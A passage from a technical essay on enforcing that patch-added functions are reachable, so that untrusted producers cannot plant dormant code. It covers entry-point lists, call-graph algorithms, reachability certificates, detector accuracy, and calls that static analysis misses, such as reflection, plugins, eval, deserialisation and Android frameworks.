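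The checker can give approvers more information by computing reachability twice, first with the old entry points and then with the new ones. Any function that appears only in the second result is reachable only because of the new declaration. An approver who sees that declaring `register` makes 40 more functions reachable has good reason to ask what they are for.

Under a stricter arrangement, the project keeps its list of approved entry points in a file that the producer can't edit. The patch may still change the Android manifest or the Python configuration, but the checker ignores any entry that isn't on the approved list. Each real entry point therefore needs a second change, made by a second party. Oracle's shared repository of GraalVM metadata shows that declarations can be kept outside the libraries they describe, although it exists to help people use those libraries, not to prevent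 library authors from writing declarations.

A separate list can also go out of date in a way that helps an attacker. If it still contains `old_export` after someone deletes that function, a producer who later adds a new function with the same name gets an approved entry point without asking. Wildcards are worse because they approve every function later added to a package. Android Developers' *Use R8 Configuration Analyzer* documents a tool that reports rules that match nothing, duplicate rules, and broad rules that make narrower ones redundant. The tool also measures how much of the app each rule affects. A reachability check should refuse wildcards in the approved list and delete entries as soon as they match nothing.

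Limits on new declarations are easy to enforce because they need no human judgement. The Google Play store is about to apply a similar limit for performance reasons. Android Developers' *Elevating app quality* says that thresholds for code optimisation will apply from February 2027, and 9to5Google reports a minimum of 25% coverage across shrinking, optimisation and obfuscation. Keep rules could still exempt three-quarters of an app. A security limit would have to be much tighter, and it should count the functions that depend on new declarations, because `register` would pass a limit on the declarations themselves. Even then, a patient producer could spread those functions over many patches, and an honest patch that adds a large new feature might exceed the limit.

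The last remedy is to require a consumer, meaning code that uses the declared item. The Linux kernel's rule on exported symbols works this way. The checker could search for reachable code that looks up a Java service file's interface or reads a Python plugin's group. The consumer must be reachable, or the producer could supply an unused one. Even a reachable consumer may be a token one, like the small, plausible module that could justify a kernel export. The requirement also raises false alarms about items whose only users are outside the codebase, as happened with ZFS.

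For a project with untrusted producers, the approved list seems the best starting point, combined with conditional edges for hidden calls and a consumer wherever one can reasonably exist. Most patches add functions, but new commands, handlers and components should be much rarer, so the extra approvals should be manageable. A limit is useful mainly for sending unusual patches to a person for review.

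### Libraries whose callers are elsewhere

A published library is the hardest case because its callers may all be in other people's repositories. If every public function counts as an entry point, the producer can make a new function pass by marking it public. The rule then applies only to private functions that no public function calls. If public functions don't count, the check rejects almost everything the library is meant to provide.

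The two-patch problem also occurs across repositories. A patch adds a public function to a library, and months later an application starts calling it. The application's reviewers see the new call and perhaps a new library version number, but are unlikely to read the function's body.

A large company can avoid much of this by keeping its libraries and programs in one repository. Google does this, so Sensenmann can propose deleting a library that no program includes. In such a repository, library functions must have callers like any other functions.

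For a library with outside users, the approved list should name each public function. Someone responsible for the library's interface then has to approve any new one. It makes sense for a person to make this decision anyway, because removing a public function can break programs that already use it.

The maintainers can also require a working example. Android Developers' *Optimization for library authors* recommends testing keep rules in a sample or integration test app that uses the library. The same app could serve as the required consumer and show a reviewer the new function in use. An example written by the function's producer shows only that the function can run. A request from an outside user, or a patch to a real application that calls the function, would be better evidence that somebody wants it.

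Applications can have the reverse problem, in which a library adds to their entry points. Android libraries can carry keep rules that apply automatically to every app that includes them, and a single package-wide rule can force R8 to retain unused code throughout the library. Since version 9.0 of Android's build plugin, publishing a library fails by default if those rules contain options that affect the whole app. If an application reads entry points from its libraries, its maintainers should recompute R whenever they update a library, and submit any new entries for the same approval as the application's own.

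## Computing whether a new function can be reached

Once a project has settled its entry points, it needs a call graph. Searching the graph is easy, but deciding which edges belong in it is hard because the program's text often doesn't show which function a call will run.

### The worklist algorithm

Most tools build the graph and search it at the same time. They keep a worklist of functions they have found but not yet examined.

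1. Mark every entry point as reachable and put it on the worklist.
2. Take a function off the worklist and find all the calls in its body.
3. For each call, work out which functions it could run, and draw an edge to each of them.
4. If one of those functions has no mark yet, mark it and put it on the worklist.
5. Go back to step 2 until the worklist is empty. Any function that still has no mark is unreachable.

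The algorithm always finishes, because a program has a limited number of functions and each goes on the worklist at most once. It also leaves `tax_table` and `tax_row` unmarked, because nothing outside the pair calls either of them.

Step 3 is simple when a call names its target directly. In object-oriented code, though, a call such as `w.write()` runs a different function depending on the class of the object `w`, and the program may have created that object far from the call.

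### Three ways to resolve a method call

*Comparing Rapid Type Analysis with Points-To Analysis in GraalVM Native Image* (Kozák, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2023) uses a small Java program to show how two methods of resolving such calls differ. The version below has new names and an extra class to show how a third method, class hierarchy analysis, differs from them.

```
interface Writer { void write(); }
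class PdfWriter implements Writer { public void write() { } }
class LogWriter implements Writer { public void write() { } }
class FaxWriter implements Writer { public void write() { } }

class Service {
    static void main() {
        save(new PdfWriter());
        log();
    }
    static void save(Writer w) { w.write(); }
    static void log() { new LogWriter(); }
}
```

The two calls in `main` are direct, so all three methods add edges from `main` to `save` and `log`. They resolve `w.write()` differently. When the program runs, `w` is always a `PdfWriter`.

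**Class hierarchy analysis** looks only at declared types. The code declares `w` as a `Writer`, and three classes implement `Writer`, so the analysis draws three edges.

**Rapid type analysis** also keeps a set S of the classes whose objects the program creates. Bacon and Sweeney introduced it for C++ in *Fast static analysis of C++ virtual function calls*, where the most precise method they tested narrowed 71% of such calls down to a single target. Tip and Palsberg (2000), in *Scalable Propagation-Based Call Graph Construction Algorithms*, write it as three rules, and the analysis computes the smallest sets that satisfy them:

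- `main` is reachable.
- If a reachable method contains `new C()`, then C is in S.
- If a reachable method contains a call `e.m()`, then for every class in S that fits the declared type of `e`, that class's version of `m` is reachable.

In the example, the analysis starts with `main`, which creates a `PdfWriter`, so S contains `PdfWriter`. Both `save` and `log` go on the worklist. In `save`, the call `w.write()` gets an edge to `PdfWriter.write`. The analysis then examines `log`, which creates a `LogWriter`. This adds `LogWriter` to S, so the analysis must return to `w.write()` and add an edge to `LogWriter.write`. Nothing creates a `FaxWriter`, so the call gets only these two edges.

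When writing such a tool, it is easy to forget to return to earlier calls. Kozák and colleagues do the lookup in both directions. A new call triggers a search through the classes created so far, and a new class triggers a search through the calls found so far. With only one of these searches, the result would depend on the order in which functions came off the worklist, and some edges would be missing.

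**Points-to analysis** tracks where each object can go. The `PdfWriter` passes from `main` into `save`, where it becomes `w`. The `LogWriter` never leaves `log`. The call therefore gets one edge, which is correct.

| Method | Edges from `w.write()` | Edges in total | Reachable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy analysis | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Rapid type analysis | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Points-to analysis | 1 | 3 | 4 |

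(The counts leave out constructors, the functions that set up new objects.)

Suppose `FaxWriter` came from an untrusted producer. Under class hierarchy analysis, `FaxWriter.write` would count as reachable, so a producer could get dormant code accepted just by giving its class the right interface. Under rapid type analysis, the method doesn't count until some reachable code creates a `FaxWriter`. This is the condition that Meta's `PhotoRenderer` example called for, but the producer can meet it by creating an object and throwing it away, as `log` does. Points-to analysis requires that the object be able to reach the call. A producer can fake that too, for example by putting the object in a list from which the program only takes other objects, but this takes more code and gives a reviewer more to notice.

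On ordinary programs, rapid type analysis does nearly as well as more precise methods. Tip and Palsberg tried several algorithms that fall between it and full points-to analysis in precision. The most precise of these found only 1.6% fewer reachable methods than rapid type analysis on average, and at most 3.0% fewer, while running up to 8.3 times slower. Kozák and colleagues found that rapid type analysis marked between 2% and 25% more methods as reachable than points-to analysis did, with the largest gaps in small programs. For Spring Petclinic, a demonstration web application, the difference was 4%, or roughly 8,000 extra methods, since the application and its libraries have about 207,000 reachable methods.

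Nobody wrote these programs to fool the analysis. A producer who knows that a project uses rapid type analysis can create a discarded object whenever it needs one, so the percentages understate how much points-to analysis helps a security check. A reasonable compromise is to run rapid type analysis on every patch and use points-to analysis when a new function is reachable only through a call like `w.write()`.

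Class hierarchy analysis relies on declared types, which Python programs may not have. Tip and Palsberg describe an even cruder technique, which draws an edge from `w.write()` to every method in the program called `write`, whatever its class. A producer can easily get past a Python checker that falls back on this technique by giving its dormant method a common name, such as `write` or `get`.

`parse_line` in the invoicing patch needs none of this. An existing request handler, which is an entry point, calls it by name, so all three methods produce the same call-graph edge and `parse_line` passes. The checker should still confirm that the name refers to the new function, because a later import or assignment in Python can rebind `parse_line` and make the handler call something else.

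### The two directions of error

A missing edge in the call graph can make a function that is in use look unreachable, and a spurious edge can make an unused function look reachable. Which error is worse depends on how the result is used.

| Who uses the graph | Effect of a missing edge | Effect of a spurious edge |
|---|---|---|
| A compiler that deletes unused code | It deletes code that the program needs | It keeps code that the program doesn't need |
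| A check on patches | It refuses a function that is in use | It accepts a function that nothing can run |

For a compiler, missing edges are more serious than spurious ones. In GraalVM, according to Kozák and colleagues, running a method that the analysis didn't mark as reachable is a fatal error. The spurious edges of rapid type analysis made their finished programs about 15% larger on average. So a compiler writer who is unsure whether to draw an edge will draw it.

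A security check should reject a function when it can't tell whether the function is reachable. If the function is in use, an honest producer will complain and can point to the call that the checker missed, whereas nobody complains when the checker accepts dormant code. But most of the available tools come from people who build compilers or clean up old code, and these tools treat a function as reachable when they are unsure, as a compiler does.

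The word "sound" can hide which mistakes an analysis makes. The Go Blog's *Finding unreachable functions with deadcode*, which introduces a tool for the Go programming language, calls an analysis "sound" if its mistakes are always on the cautious side. For a tool that reports unused code, this means that every function it lists really can't run, but it may miss some functions that can't run. That guarantee suits someone deleting code, but someone guarding against dormant code needs to worry about the functions that aren't on the list.

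One way to use such tools safely is to compute two graphs. The generous graph includes every edge that might exist, and the strict graph includes only direct calls and calls for which points-to analysis finds a single class. A function passes if it is reachable in the strict graph and fails if it is unreachable even in the generous one. A person reviews the rest, or the producer has to supply more evidence. If the generous graph came from rapid type analysis, `PdfWriter.write` would pass, `FaxWriter.write` would fail, and `LogWriter.write` would need review or more evidence.

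The strict graph can also use methods that a compiler must avoid. Kozák and colleagues mention an analysis by Grech and others that is faster and more precise but deliberately incomplete, so it may miss some reachable code. They rule it out for GraalVM, but in a patch check these omissions would only cause more false alarms about functions that are in use.

### Why no algorithm decides exactly

It would be better to have a graph with no errors in either direction, but no algorithm can produce one for every program. Suppose somebody claims to have written `can_run`, which takes a program and the name of a function and always correctly answers whether any run of the program could execute that function. Then consider this program:

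```
def main():
    if not can_run(my_source, "f"):
        f()
```

Here `my_source` is the program's own text, which it can read from its file. If `can_run` returns yes, the program skips `f`, so the result is wrong. If it returns no, the program calls `f`, so the result is wrong again. If it never returns, it doesn't do what its author claimed. So `can_run` can't exist.

This is a version of Alan Turing's 1936 argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The difficulty also arises in programs that weren't designed to cause it. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could test the even numbers in turn and call `f` only if it found an exception. Mathematicians have not settled the conjecture, so nobody knows whether `f` can run.

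A useful check is still possible despite the proof. The worklist algorithm quickly gives an exact answer about any finite graph it is given. A checker may also answer "don't know", which `can_run` is not allowed to do. The reachability requirement can reject a function when the answer is "don't know", since the producer must prove that the function can be reached.

Someone can show that a function can run by finding an input that makes it run, but testing cannot show that it will never run, because an untried input might reach it.

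### Certificates for either answer

The idea of a certificate comes from Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code: the producer does the searching and leaves the project only the checking.

To show that a function is reachable, the producer submits a chain of call sites. The checker then confirms that:

- the chain starts at an entry point on the project's approved list
- each call site is in the body of the function before it, and the call there can run the next function
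- the chain ends at the new function

For `parse_line`, the chain is a single call from the request handler. Go's `deadcode` command already prints chains like this. Its documentation (Go, 2023) gives an example with six calls, each with its line number and a label saying whether the call is direct (`static`) or depends on an object or a stored function (`dynamic`). `deadcode` chooses a chain made up entirely of direct calls over other chains, even when it is longer, and a chain that starts in the program over one that starts in a test. Both choices suit a security check, since direct calls are the easiest to verify and a test is weaker evidence of use.

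A `dynamic` step needs more evidence than a line number. To show that `w.write()` can run `LogWriter.write`, a certificate based on rapid type analysis would need a second chain, leading to the code that creates a `LogWriter`. A certificate based on points-to analysis would have to trace the object from that code to the call, and in the example there is no such path. The chain that `deadcode` prints doesn't include where the object came from, so a project would have to add that information.

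The opposite claim, that a function is unreachable, also has a certificate. It is a set of functions with three properties:

1. It contains every entry point.
2. It is closed under calls, meaning that if a function is in the set, so is everything that function may call.
3. It does not contain the function in question.

Any chain of calls starts inside the set, and each call leads to another member, so no chain can reach a function outside it. The argument still holds if the set also contains unreachable functions, because Reach(R, G) is the smallest set with the first two properties and is therefore a subset of it.

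For `tax_table`, the set could be every function in the invoicing service except `tax_table` and `tax_row`. Submitting only the two excluded functions is shorter. The checker then confirms that neither is an entry point and that no other function calls either of them.

The two kinds of certificate differ in how much of the call graph must be correct. A chain depends only on the calls in it, so a chain of six calls can be checked by looking at six places in the code, and it stays valid if edges are missing elsewhere in the graph. A closed set depends on the whole program, so the checker has to look at every call, and one missing edge that leads out of the set invalidates the certificate.

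A producer who wants a patch accepted would submit a chain. Closed sets are more useful to someone who proposes to delete a function, or to a project that wants to explain why it refused one. They could also help an aircraft software team argue that nothing can start deactivated code by accident.

The producer can find a chain with any analysis, however unreliable, or with an AI model's guess, because the checker rejects a wrong chain when it examines the calls. The checker must be right about what each call can run, so it should resolve names the same way as the language's own compiler or interpreter. Otherwise, a producer could exploit the differences.

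### How accurate the detectors are

Researchers usually report precision and recall for tools that detect unused functions. Precision is the share of reported functions that are unused, and recall is the share of unused functions that the tool reports. In a patch check, low precision means false alarms about functions in use, and low recall means the check misses unused functions.

Dead Code Finder applies rapid type analysis to Java programs. Its entry points are main methods and methods that control how the program saves and restores objects. It also infers some calls that don't appear in the code, such as the one that starts a new thread. Romano (2018), in *Exploring the use of rapid type analysis for detecting the dead method*, tested the tool on four open-source desktop applications. It averaged 84% precision and 87% recall, and was more accurate overall than the three other tools in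 the comparison.

JavaScript is harder to analyse because its programs can change so much as they run. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (Malavolta, Nirghin and colleagues, 2023) presents Lacuna, a tool that addresses this by running several analysers and merging their call graphs. The researchers identified the unused functions in 39 versions of the same to-do list application, each by different developers, and tried 127 combinations of analysers. The best combination overall paired TAJS, which approximates what the code could do without running it, with an analyser that opens the application in a browser and records which functions run.

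| Tool | Programs | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead Code Finder | 4 Java applications | 84% | 87% |
| Lacuna, best pair | 39 JavaScript applications | 82.5% | 97.2% |
| Lacuna, five analysers | The same 39 | 88.1% | 54.3% |
| UFFRemover, with scripted use | The same 39 | 94.9% | 79.1% |
| Muzeel | The same 39 | 63.2% | 68.5% |

Spurious edges can make Lacuna miss unused functions, as the result for five analysers shows. Those five include the best pair, and merging more graphs can only add edges, so Lacuna reports fewer functions as unused than it does with the pair alone. Precision rises by a few points, but recall falls to 54.3%. As a patch check, this version would let through nearly half of the unused functions.

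Precision also varies widely around the average. The best pair's precision was 99.2% on one application and 20.7% on another. When Malavolta and colleagues then tried well-known websites, TAJS failed on seven of them because it didn't support some newer parts of JavaScript, including the now widely used `let` keyword. A project should test a detector on its own code before relying on figures from a study.

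It should also expect more false alarms than the precision figures suggest. In an application with 1,000 methods, 160 would be unused at the average share in Romano and colleagues' survey of desktop applications. At its average accuracy, Dead Code Finder would report about 166 methods, of which 139 would be unused and 27 in use, and it would miss another 21 unused ones. The 27 false alarms are about 3% of the methods in use.

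Now suppose that patches add 1,000 new functions and only 10 are unused. If the error rates stay the same, the check will refuse about 9 of those 10, along with about 31 that are in use. More than three-quarters of its refusals will be false alarms. This is a good reason to let a producer answer a refusal with a chain of calls.

These studies also measured recall on code whose authors weren't hiding anything. A producer can run the same detector before submitting a patch and keep changing the code until the detector reports nothing. Even a detector with 97% recall would be of little use against such a producer if the 3% of cases it misses are easy to imitate.

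Go's developers describe the known limits of `deadcode` but don't give accuracy figures. The tool uses rapid type analysis, starting from each program's main and initialisation functions. The Go Blog describes it as sound for calls through objects, stored functions and reflection. It doesn't account for calls from assembly code or for functions that a `go:linkname` comment connects under another name. As a result, it wrongly reports some functions in use as unreachable, but this rarely matters outside Go's own runtime code.

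A security check should pay more attention to some of the tool's defaults:

- It doesn't report unused functions in generated files, which it recognises by a comment. A producer could add that comment to a file written by hand. The `-generated` option turns the exception off.
- Each analysis covers one combination of operating system, processor and build options. Go suggests running the tool once for each combination of interest and keeping only the functions that are unused in all of them. That is sensible for deleting code, but it lets a producer put the only call to a function in a version for a system that nobody uses. A project should count only the versions it actually releases.
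- With the `-test` option, functions that only tests call no longer appear in the report. This is helpful for finding gaps in test coverage, but a project that doesn't accept every test as evidence of use should leave it off.

### The cost of checking every patch

A project that checks every patch needs an up-to-date call graph, and the simplest way to get one is to rebuild it for each patch. For Spring Petclinic, points-to analysis took 159 seconds on a 16-thread machine, and rapid type analysis cut that by 64%, to just under a minute. Checking 400 patches one after another would take about 18 hours with points-to analysis and a little over 6 with rapid type analysis. Either is practical, especially if several machines share the work. But points-to analysis of the largest program in the study took 37 minutes, which few projects would accept for each patch.

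The alternative is to reuse the results from the previous version, which works best for small changes. In one test with a Java program, *An Incremental Algorithm for Algebraic Program Analysis* (2024) measured the time needed to update facts about where variables get their values. The update took 2% as long as a full analysis after a change to 2% of the program, and 15% as long after a change to 20%.

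*SemanticForge* (2025) reports the most encouraging update times. It maintains a graph of the relationships within a repository to help an AI model write code that fits the repository. Across 5,000 real commits, updating the graph took 0.18 seconds for changes to 1 to 5 files and 1.73 seconds for changes to more than 20. This was 96% faster than rebuilding it. But these times may not apply to a security check, because a graph can still help a model write code when some of its edges are wrong.

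More detailed analyses can still take a lot of time and memory even when they reuse earlier results. In *Scaling Inter-procedural Dataflow Analysis on the Cloud* (2024), incremental updates took 10 minutes on average with 270 workers and 3.3 terabytes of memory. Updates for the Apache web server, a smaller program, took one or two minutes with 40 workers.

Reuse depends on recognising what has stayed the same. Java analysis tools often split a line such as `x = x + y + z` into smaller steps and give each intermediate result a numbered name. Inserting one line near the top of a method can change all the numbers below it, so a tool that compares the text of these steps finds changes where there are none. *Increasing the Precision of IR Mapping for Incremental Dataflow Analysis* (Jana, Goradiya and Khedker, 2026) describes a case in which a standard comparison reported 219 changed lines when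 the developers had changed only 13. The paper's method matches the intermediate results through the unchanged source lines. On eight Java projects, it reduced the number of apparent changes by more than 82% on average and took less than a quarter of a second per project.

In related work on data-flow analysis, Jana and colleagues found that the analysis reported changes in parts of a program that the edit didn't affect. They didn't study call graphs, but points-to analysis has the same problem. A patch check with this fault could flag a producer for functions that the patch never touched, and reviewers would soon stop trusting its reports.

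Kozák and colleagues also tried to save time by storing a summary of each method, which lists the calls it makes and the objects it creates. They reused the summary if the method's code was unchanged. They could reuse more than 60% of the summaries for Spring Petclinic, but the analysis didn't get noticeably faster. The methods with reusable summaries accounted for only about a third of the time spent reading code. They attribute this to limits of their prototype, which couldn't reuse summaries for many of the most time-consuming methods.

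When a patch adds a call, the checker can add the new target to the worklist and continue from the previous result. Removing a call needs more care, because the target may still be reachable by another route, or it may belong to a group of functions now called only by each other. The target still has callers in both cases, so checking for callers can't tell them apart. The safe approach is to search the whole graph again from the entry points, reusing the stored edges for unchanged functions if the patch hasn't altered what their calls can run.

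Stored certificates can reduce the computation needed. If the project keeps one chain for each accepted function, a new patch can only invalidate chains that pass through code it changes or that depend on declarations or objects it affects. The checker verifies those chains again and looks for a replacement when one fails. If it finds none, the patch has disconnected a function that used to be reachable, and the patch's producer must delete that function or explain why it should stay.

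## Calls that static analysis misses

The methods so far depend on the source code showing which functions a call could run, even if it shows too many. For some calls the source code doesn't show this, because the program works out the target as it runs, reads it from a file, or leaves the call to a framework that the checker never analyses. Each case can leave an edge out of the graph, and the patch check then rejects functions that are in use.

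A greater danger is that a project tired of false alarms about functions in use may set the checker to count possible calls it can't confirm, and some unused functions will then pass too. Hidden calls also undermine the purpose of the requirement, because if a program takes a function's name from a configuration file or a web request, someone can run dormant code without submitting a second patch.

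### Names in strings

Python's `getattr` looks up a name in a module or an object:

```
run = getattr(refunds, "refund_hook")
run(order)
```

The name is written out in full, so a checker can treat the first line as `run = refunds.refund_hook` and draw the edge. It loses nothing. A small change makes the call much harder to resolve:

```
run = getattr(refunds, order.kind + "_hook")
run(order)
```

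The checker can determine only that the function's name ends in `_hook`. If `order.kind` comes from a web request, the rest of the name isn't in the code. The checker can either list every function in `refunds` with that ending, which is probably too many, or leave the call unresolved.

Tools also give up on names that a person would find obvious. Here is a Java example:

```
String name = "PdfWriter";
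Class<?> c = Class.forName(name);
((PdfWriter) c.newInstance()).write();
```

*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) describes a program like this one. OPAL, a framework for analysing Java programs, misses the call on the last line because its code accepts a string constant at that point but returns nothing for a variable, even one that can hold only one name. In an earlier benchmark cited in the paper, OPAL resolved 6 of 16 reflection tests.

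Other tools follow strings and objects further. *Reflection Analysis for Java* proposed using points-to information to approximate the targets of reflective calls, when most tools ignored reflection or handled it incompletely. Tools differ in which names they treat as constant and which as computed, so a project should test its own checker before telling producers what they may write.

### Plugins, and the case of `refund_hook`

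In the invoicing patch, `refund_hook` has no visible caller because its name is in a configuration file:

```
[hooks]
refund = invoices.refunds:refund_hook
```

The service reads the file like this:

```
def load_hooks(config):
    for event, target in config["hooks"].items():
        module, name = target.split(":")
        HOOKS[event] = getattr(import_module(module), name)

def issue_refund(order):
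    HOOKS["refund"](order)
```

A checker that reads only Python finds that `load_hooks` calls `getattr` with an unknown name and that `issue_refund` calls an unknown function. It wrongly rejects `refund_hook`, which is in use.

The checker can avoid this by reading the configuration file too. `refund_hook` should pass if the file in the repository names it and both `load_hooks` and `issue_refund` are reachable. The project can record this as a declared edge, as described earlier, but the edge should start at `issue_refund`. An edge from `load_hooks` shows only that the service loads `refund_hook`, which would happen at every start even if nothing ever called `HOOKS["refund"]` to run it.

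If the operators keep a separate configuration file on the production server, the checker can't read it, and someone with access to the file has to approve the edge. Wherever the file is kept, it needs the same protection as code, because anyone who can edit it can replace `refund_hook` with the name of another function in the program, and the service will run that function at the next refund. The check should treat an edit to the `[hooks]` section as a patch that adds a call.

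### Function tables, callbacks and proxies

Programs often keep functions in a table and choose one by a key:

```
FORMATS = {"pdf": write_pdf, "xml": write_xml}
FORMATS[kind](invoice)
```

The checker can draw an edge to each function even if it can't determine the value of `kind`, because both function names are in the source. The eBPF verifier does the same with jump tables. In C, a program can store a function's address in a variable and call the function through it. A tool can draw edges from such a call to every function whose address the program takes and whose parameters fit the call. These methods produce spurious edges rather than missing real ones. For example, a producer could add a dormant function to `FORMATS` under a key that no request ever sends, and the function would count as reachable.

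A callback is a function that a program hands to other code to call later. Java programmers often write callbacks as lambdas, which are short functions without names:

```
Runnable task = () -> sendReminder();
task.run();
```

Zhong, Wold and Windmann (2026), in *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth*, found that Soot, a Java analysis framework, missed the call inside a lambda when it ran class hierarchy analysis with default settings. Java's compiled code doesn't name a lambda's target as it does for an ordinary call. The program connects the two at run time through an instruction called `invokedynamic`. Soot drew an edge to a placeholder instead of the target, so everything that only the lambda called looked unreachable. WALA, another framework, found the call using rapid type analysis. Java has had lambdas since 2014, so a reachability check with this fault would reject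 a good deal of ordinary code.

Proxies are harder because the class that receives the call doesn't exist until the program runs:

```
Ledger ledger = (Ledger) Proxy.newProxyInstance(
    loader, new Class<?>[] { Ledger.class }, auditor);
ledger.record(payment);
```

`newProxyInstance` creates a class that implements `Ledger` and passes every call on it to `auditor.invoke`. Class hierarchy analysis would draw edges from `ledger.record` to the `record` method of every class in the source that implements `Ledger`, but none of those methods runs here. It would miss the call to `auditor.invoke`, which does run. A tool can recover that call only if its developers have added explicit support for `newProxyInstance`.

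### Code in strings

`eval` takes a string and runs it as code:

```
eval(rule["check"] + "(invoice)")
```

If a string run as code is entirely constant, the checker can parse it and treat the calls in it like any others. If part of the string comes from a file or a request, the checker usually can't recover any calls from it. For example, `rule["check"]` could hold an entire program, even if the programmer expected only a function's name.

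For a project with untrusted producers, `eval` is worse than `getattr`. In the earlier examples, `getattr` could call any function in `refunds`, but a patch had to put the function there first. Code that reaches `eval` from a database or a network connection was never in a patch, so it isn't in A and the reachability rule doesn't cover it. A project should refuse new calls to `eval` and Python's similar `exec` on non-constant strings, whatever the call graph shows.

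### Stored objects, native code and frameworks

Deserialisation rebuilds an object from stored bytes, and rebuilding it can run code. This Java class calls a method while a program is loading it:

```
class Draft implements Serializable {
    private Runnable onLoad;
    private void readObject(ObjectInputStream in) throws Exception {
        in.defaultReadObject();
        onLoad.run();
    }
}
```

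A program that loads a file containing a `Draft` runs this `readObject` method, even if the program's source never creates a `Draft` or calls the method. `onLoad.run()` then runs whatever object the file supplied. *Seneca* (Santos, Mirakhorli and Shokri, 2024) lists six callbacks that Java can run while it stores or loads an object, four of them during loading. Points-to analysis fails here because Java's own loading code creates the objects, from bytes that the analyser doesn't have. Class hierarchy and rapid type analysis handle part of the problem but add many spurious edges. The Seneca tool tracks which variables hold data from the stored bytes to work out which callbacks could run, and it handled all six in the researchers' tests.

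They also show how an attacker can use this mechanism. The program contains a class much like `Draft` and another class whose `run` method executes a system command. The attacker sends a file that combines the two, and the command runs while the program loads the file. The program checks whether the object is of the expected type only after loading finishes.

A serialisable class that nothing in the program creates may be dormant code that an outsider can run by sending the program serialised data. If a reachability check rejects the class, that could be a false alarm, because the service may load objects of that class from old files, but it could equally block one half of an attack. The producer should have to show which reachable code writes such objects or legitimately receives them.

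Native code is code in another language, usually C, that a Java or Python program calls. A Java analyser sees only a declaration:

```
private native void syncAccounts(Listener done);
```

A native method has no Java body for the analyser to examine, so if its C code calls a Java method, the analyser misses that call. The analyser can also lose track of objects that native code creates. Tools use hand-written models of common native methods to address this, but the models have gaps. Rafieian and colleagues found that the analysis tool WALA had no model for a native method that Java uses to list the fields of a class. As a result, WALA missed four calls in one application, in code that fetched a field by name.

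Frameworks cause a similar problem, because they call the program as much as the program calls them. On older versions of Android, an app could do background work like this:

```
class SyncTask extends AsyncTask<Void, Void, Void> {
    protected Void doInBackground(Void... none) { return sync(); }
}
new SyncTask().execute();
```

When an Android app calls `execute` on an `AsyncTask`, Android then calls the task's `doInBackground` method. The app contains no call to `doInBackground`, so an analyser that doesn't model `AsyncTask` will report that method as unused, along with the `sync` method it calls. Web frameworks call request handlers in the same way. The analyser needs a list of every method that the framework may call, and frameworks often don't document them all.

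### How much the tools miss

Researchers usually measure missing edges by running a program, recording its calls and looking for them in the static graph. Recall here is the share of recorded behaviour that the graph contains, whereas in the previous section it was the share of unused functions that a dead-code detector reported. Low recall in a call graph leads tools to report functions as unused when they are in use.

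Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2020), in *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, measured the recall of static call graphs for 31 real Java programs against behavior recorded while running the programs' own tests and tool-generated ones. Median recall was 0.884. The best available support for dynamic features raised it to 0.935 but made the analysis much slower. The main causes of the gaps were objects that native code creates or accesses, and calls that the Java virtual machine (the program that runs compiled Java code) makes on its own. Reflective method calls were not a main cause, so a project that banned reflection would still get many of the false reports of unreachable code.

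Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Total Recall?* that test-based measurements of missed calls can be badly wrong. A unit test may directly call a function that the program never reaches from its main function. A call graph that starts from the main function correctly omits this call, but the measurement counts it as a miss. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that Sui and colleagues guarded against this by counting only reachable methods. However, the tests Sui and colleagues used covered a median of only about 55% of branches.

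Helm and colleagues started both the static analysis and the recorded runs from the same entry points. They collected inputs from public sources, added more by hand to reach uncovered code, and then used a fuzzer, which generates new inputs and keeps those that run new parts of the program. Let S be the calls in the static graph, D the calls in the recorded runs and G all the calls that could ever happen. D is a subset of G, so:

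|S ∩ D| / |S| ≤ |S ∩ G| / |S|

Measured precision is never higher than true precision, and adding inputs can only raise it towards the true figure. Measured recall, |S ∩ D| / |D|, can be too high or too low, because the set of recorded calls, D, is also the denominator. Suppose a program can make ten calls and the static call graph, S, contains eight of them, so true recall is 80%. If the recorded runs make four calls that are all in the graph, measured recall is 100%. If two of those four are missing from the graph, it is 50%.

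Researchers tested eight call-graph implementations from four frameworks on four Java programs. The same algorithm could perform quite differently in different frameworks, and results for one program didn't always hold for another. A graph's size was also a poor guide to its quality, because a small graph may be precise or may be missing many calls. The researchers advise measuring a particular implementation on the kind of program it will analyse.

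Reflection is too common to ignore, even if other causes of missed calls matter more in the Java programs that Sui and colleagues studied. Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju (2017) found that 78% of the Java projects they examined contained reflection that an analyser couldn't safely disregard. Proxies were also widespread.

#### Android apps

Static analysis does far worse on Android. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) ran 13 static tools on 1,000 apps from 2023. They also ran each app for five minutes with random taps and other inputs, and recorded which methods executed. On the 126 apps that all 13 tools analyzed successfully, the tools missed an average of 61% of the methods that had executed.

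This probably understates the problem. The random inputs executed only 8% of an app's methods on average across the 1,000 apps, and the 126 apps were probably among the simplest, since they didn't crash any tool or exceed the one-hour limit.

FlowDroid, one of the 13 tools, can build its graph in several ways:

| Method in FlowDroid | Share of the app's own methods in the graph | Executed methods missed per app, on average |
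|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy analysis | 66% | 1,294 |
| Rapid type analysis | 52% | 1,499 |
| Points-to analysis | 12% | 1,965 |

The last column includes methods from libraries. A patch check that used FlowDroid's points-to analysis would treat seven-eighths of a typical app's own code as unused. Developers are unlikely to have written that much unused code.

The more precise methods missed more calls here, whereas Sui and colleagues found that precision made little difference to recall. Samhi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the algorithms or their implementations caused the misses. They probably occur partly because rapid type analysis and points-to analysis, unlike class hierarchy analysis, depend on finding where a program creates an object, and on Android the framework creates many objects. The strict graph proposed in the previous section relies partly on points-to analysis,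 so on Android it would send a large share of honest patches to a person.

Missing entry points explain much of the gap. About one in six executed methods were entry points, meaning they ran without any call from inside the app, and the tools missed 34.5% of them. These missed entry points made up 20.3% of all missed methods. The other 79.7% were reached from entry points, directly or through other calls. One undeclared callback can therefore cause many refusals, and declaring it can clear them. This suggests that an Android project should improve its list of entry points before looking for a better algorithm.

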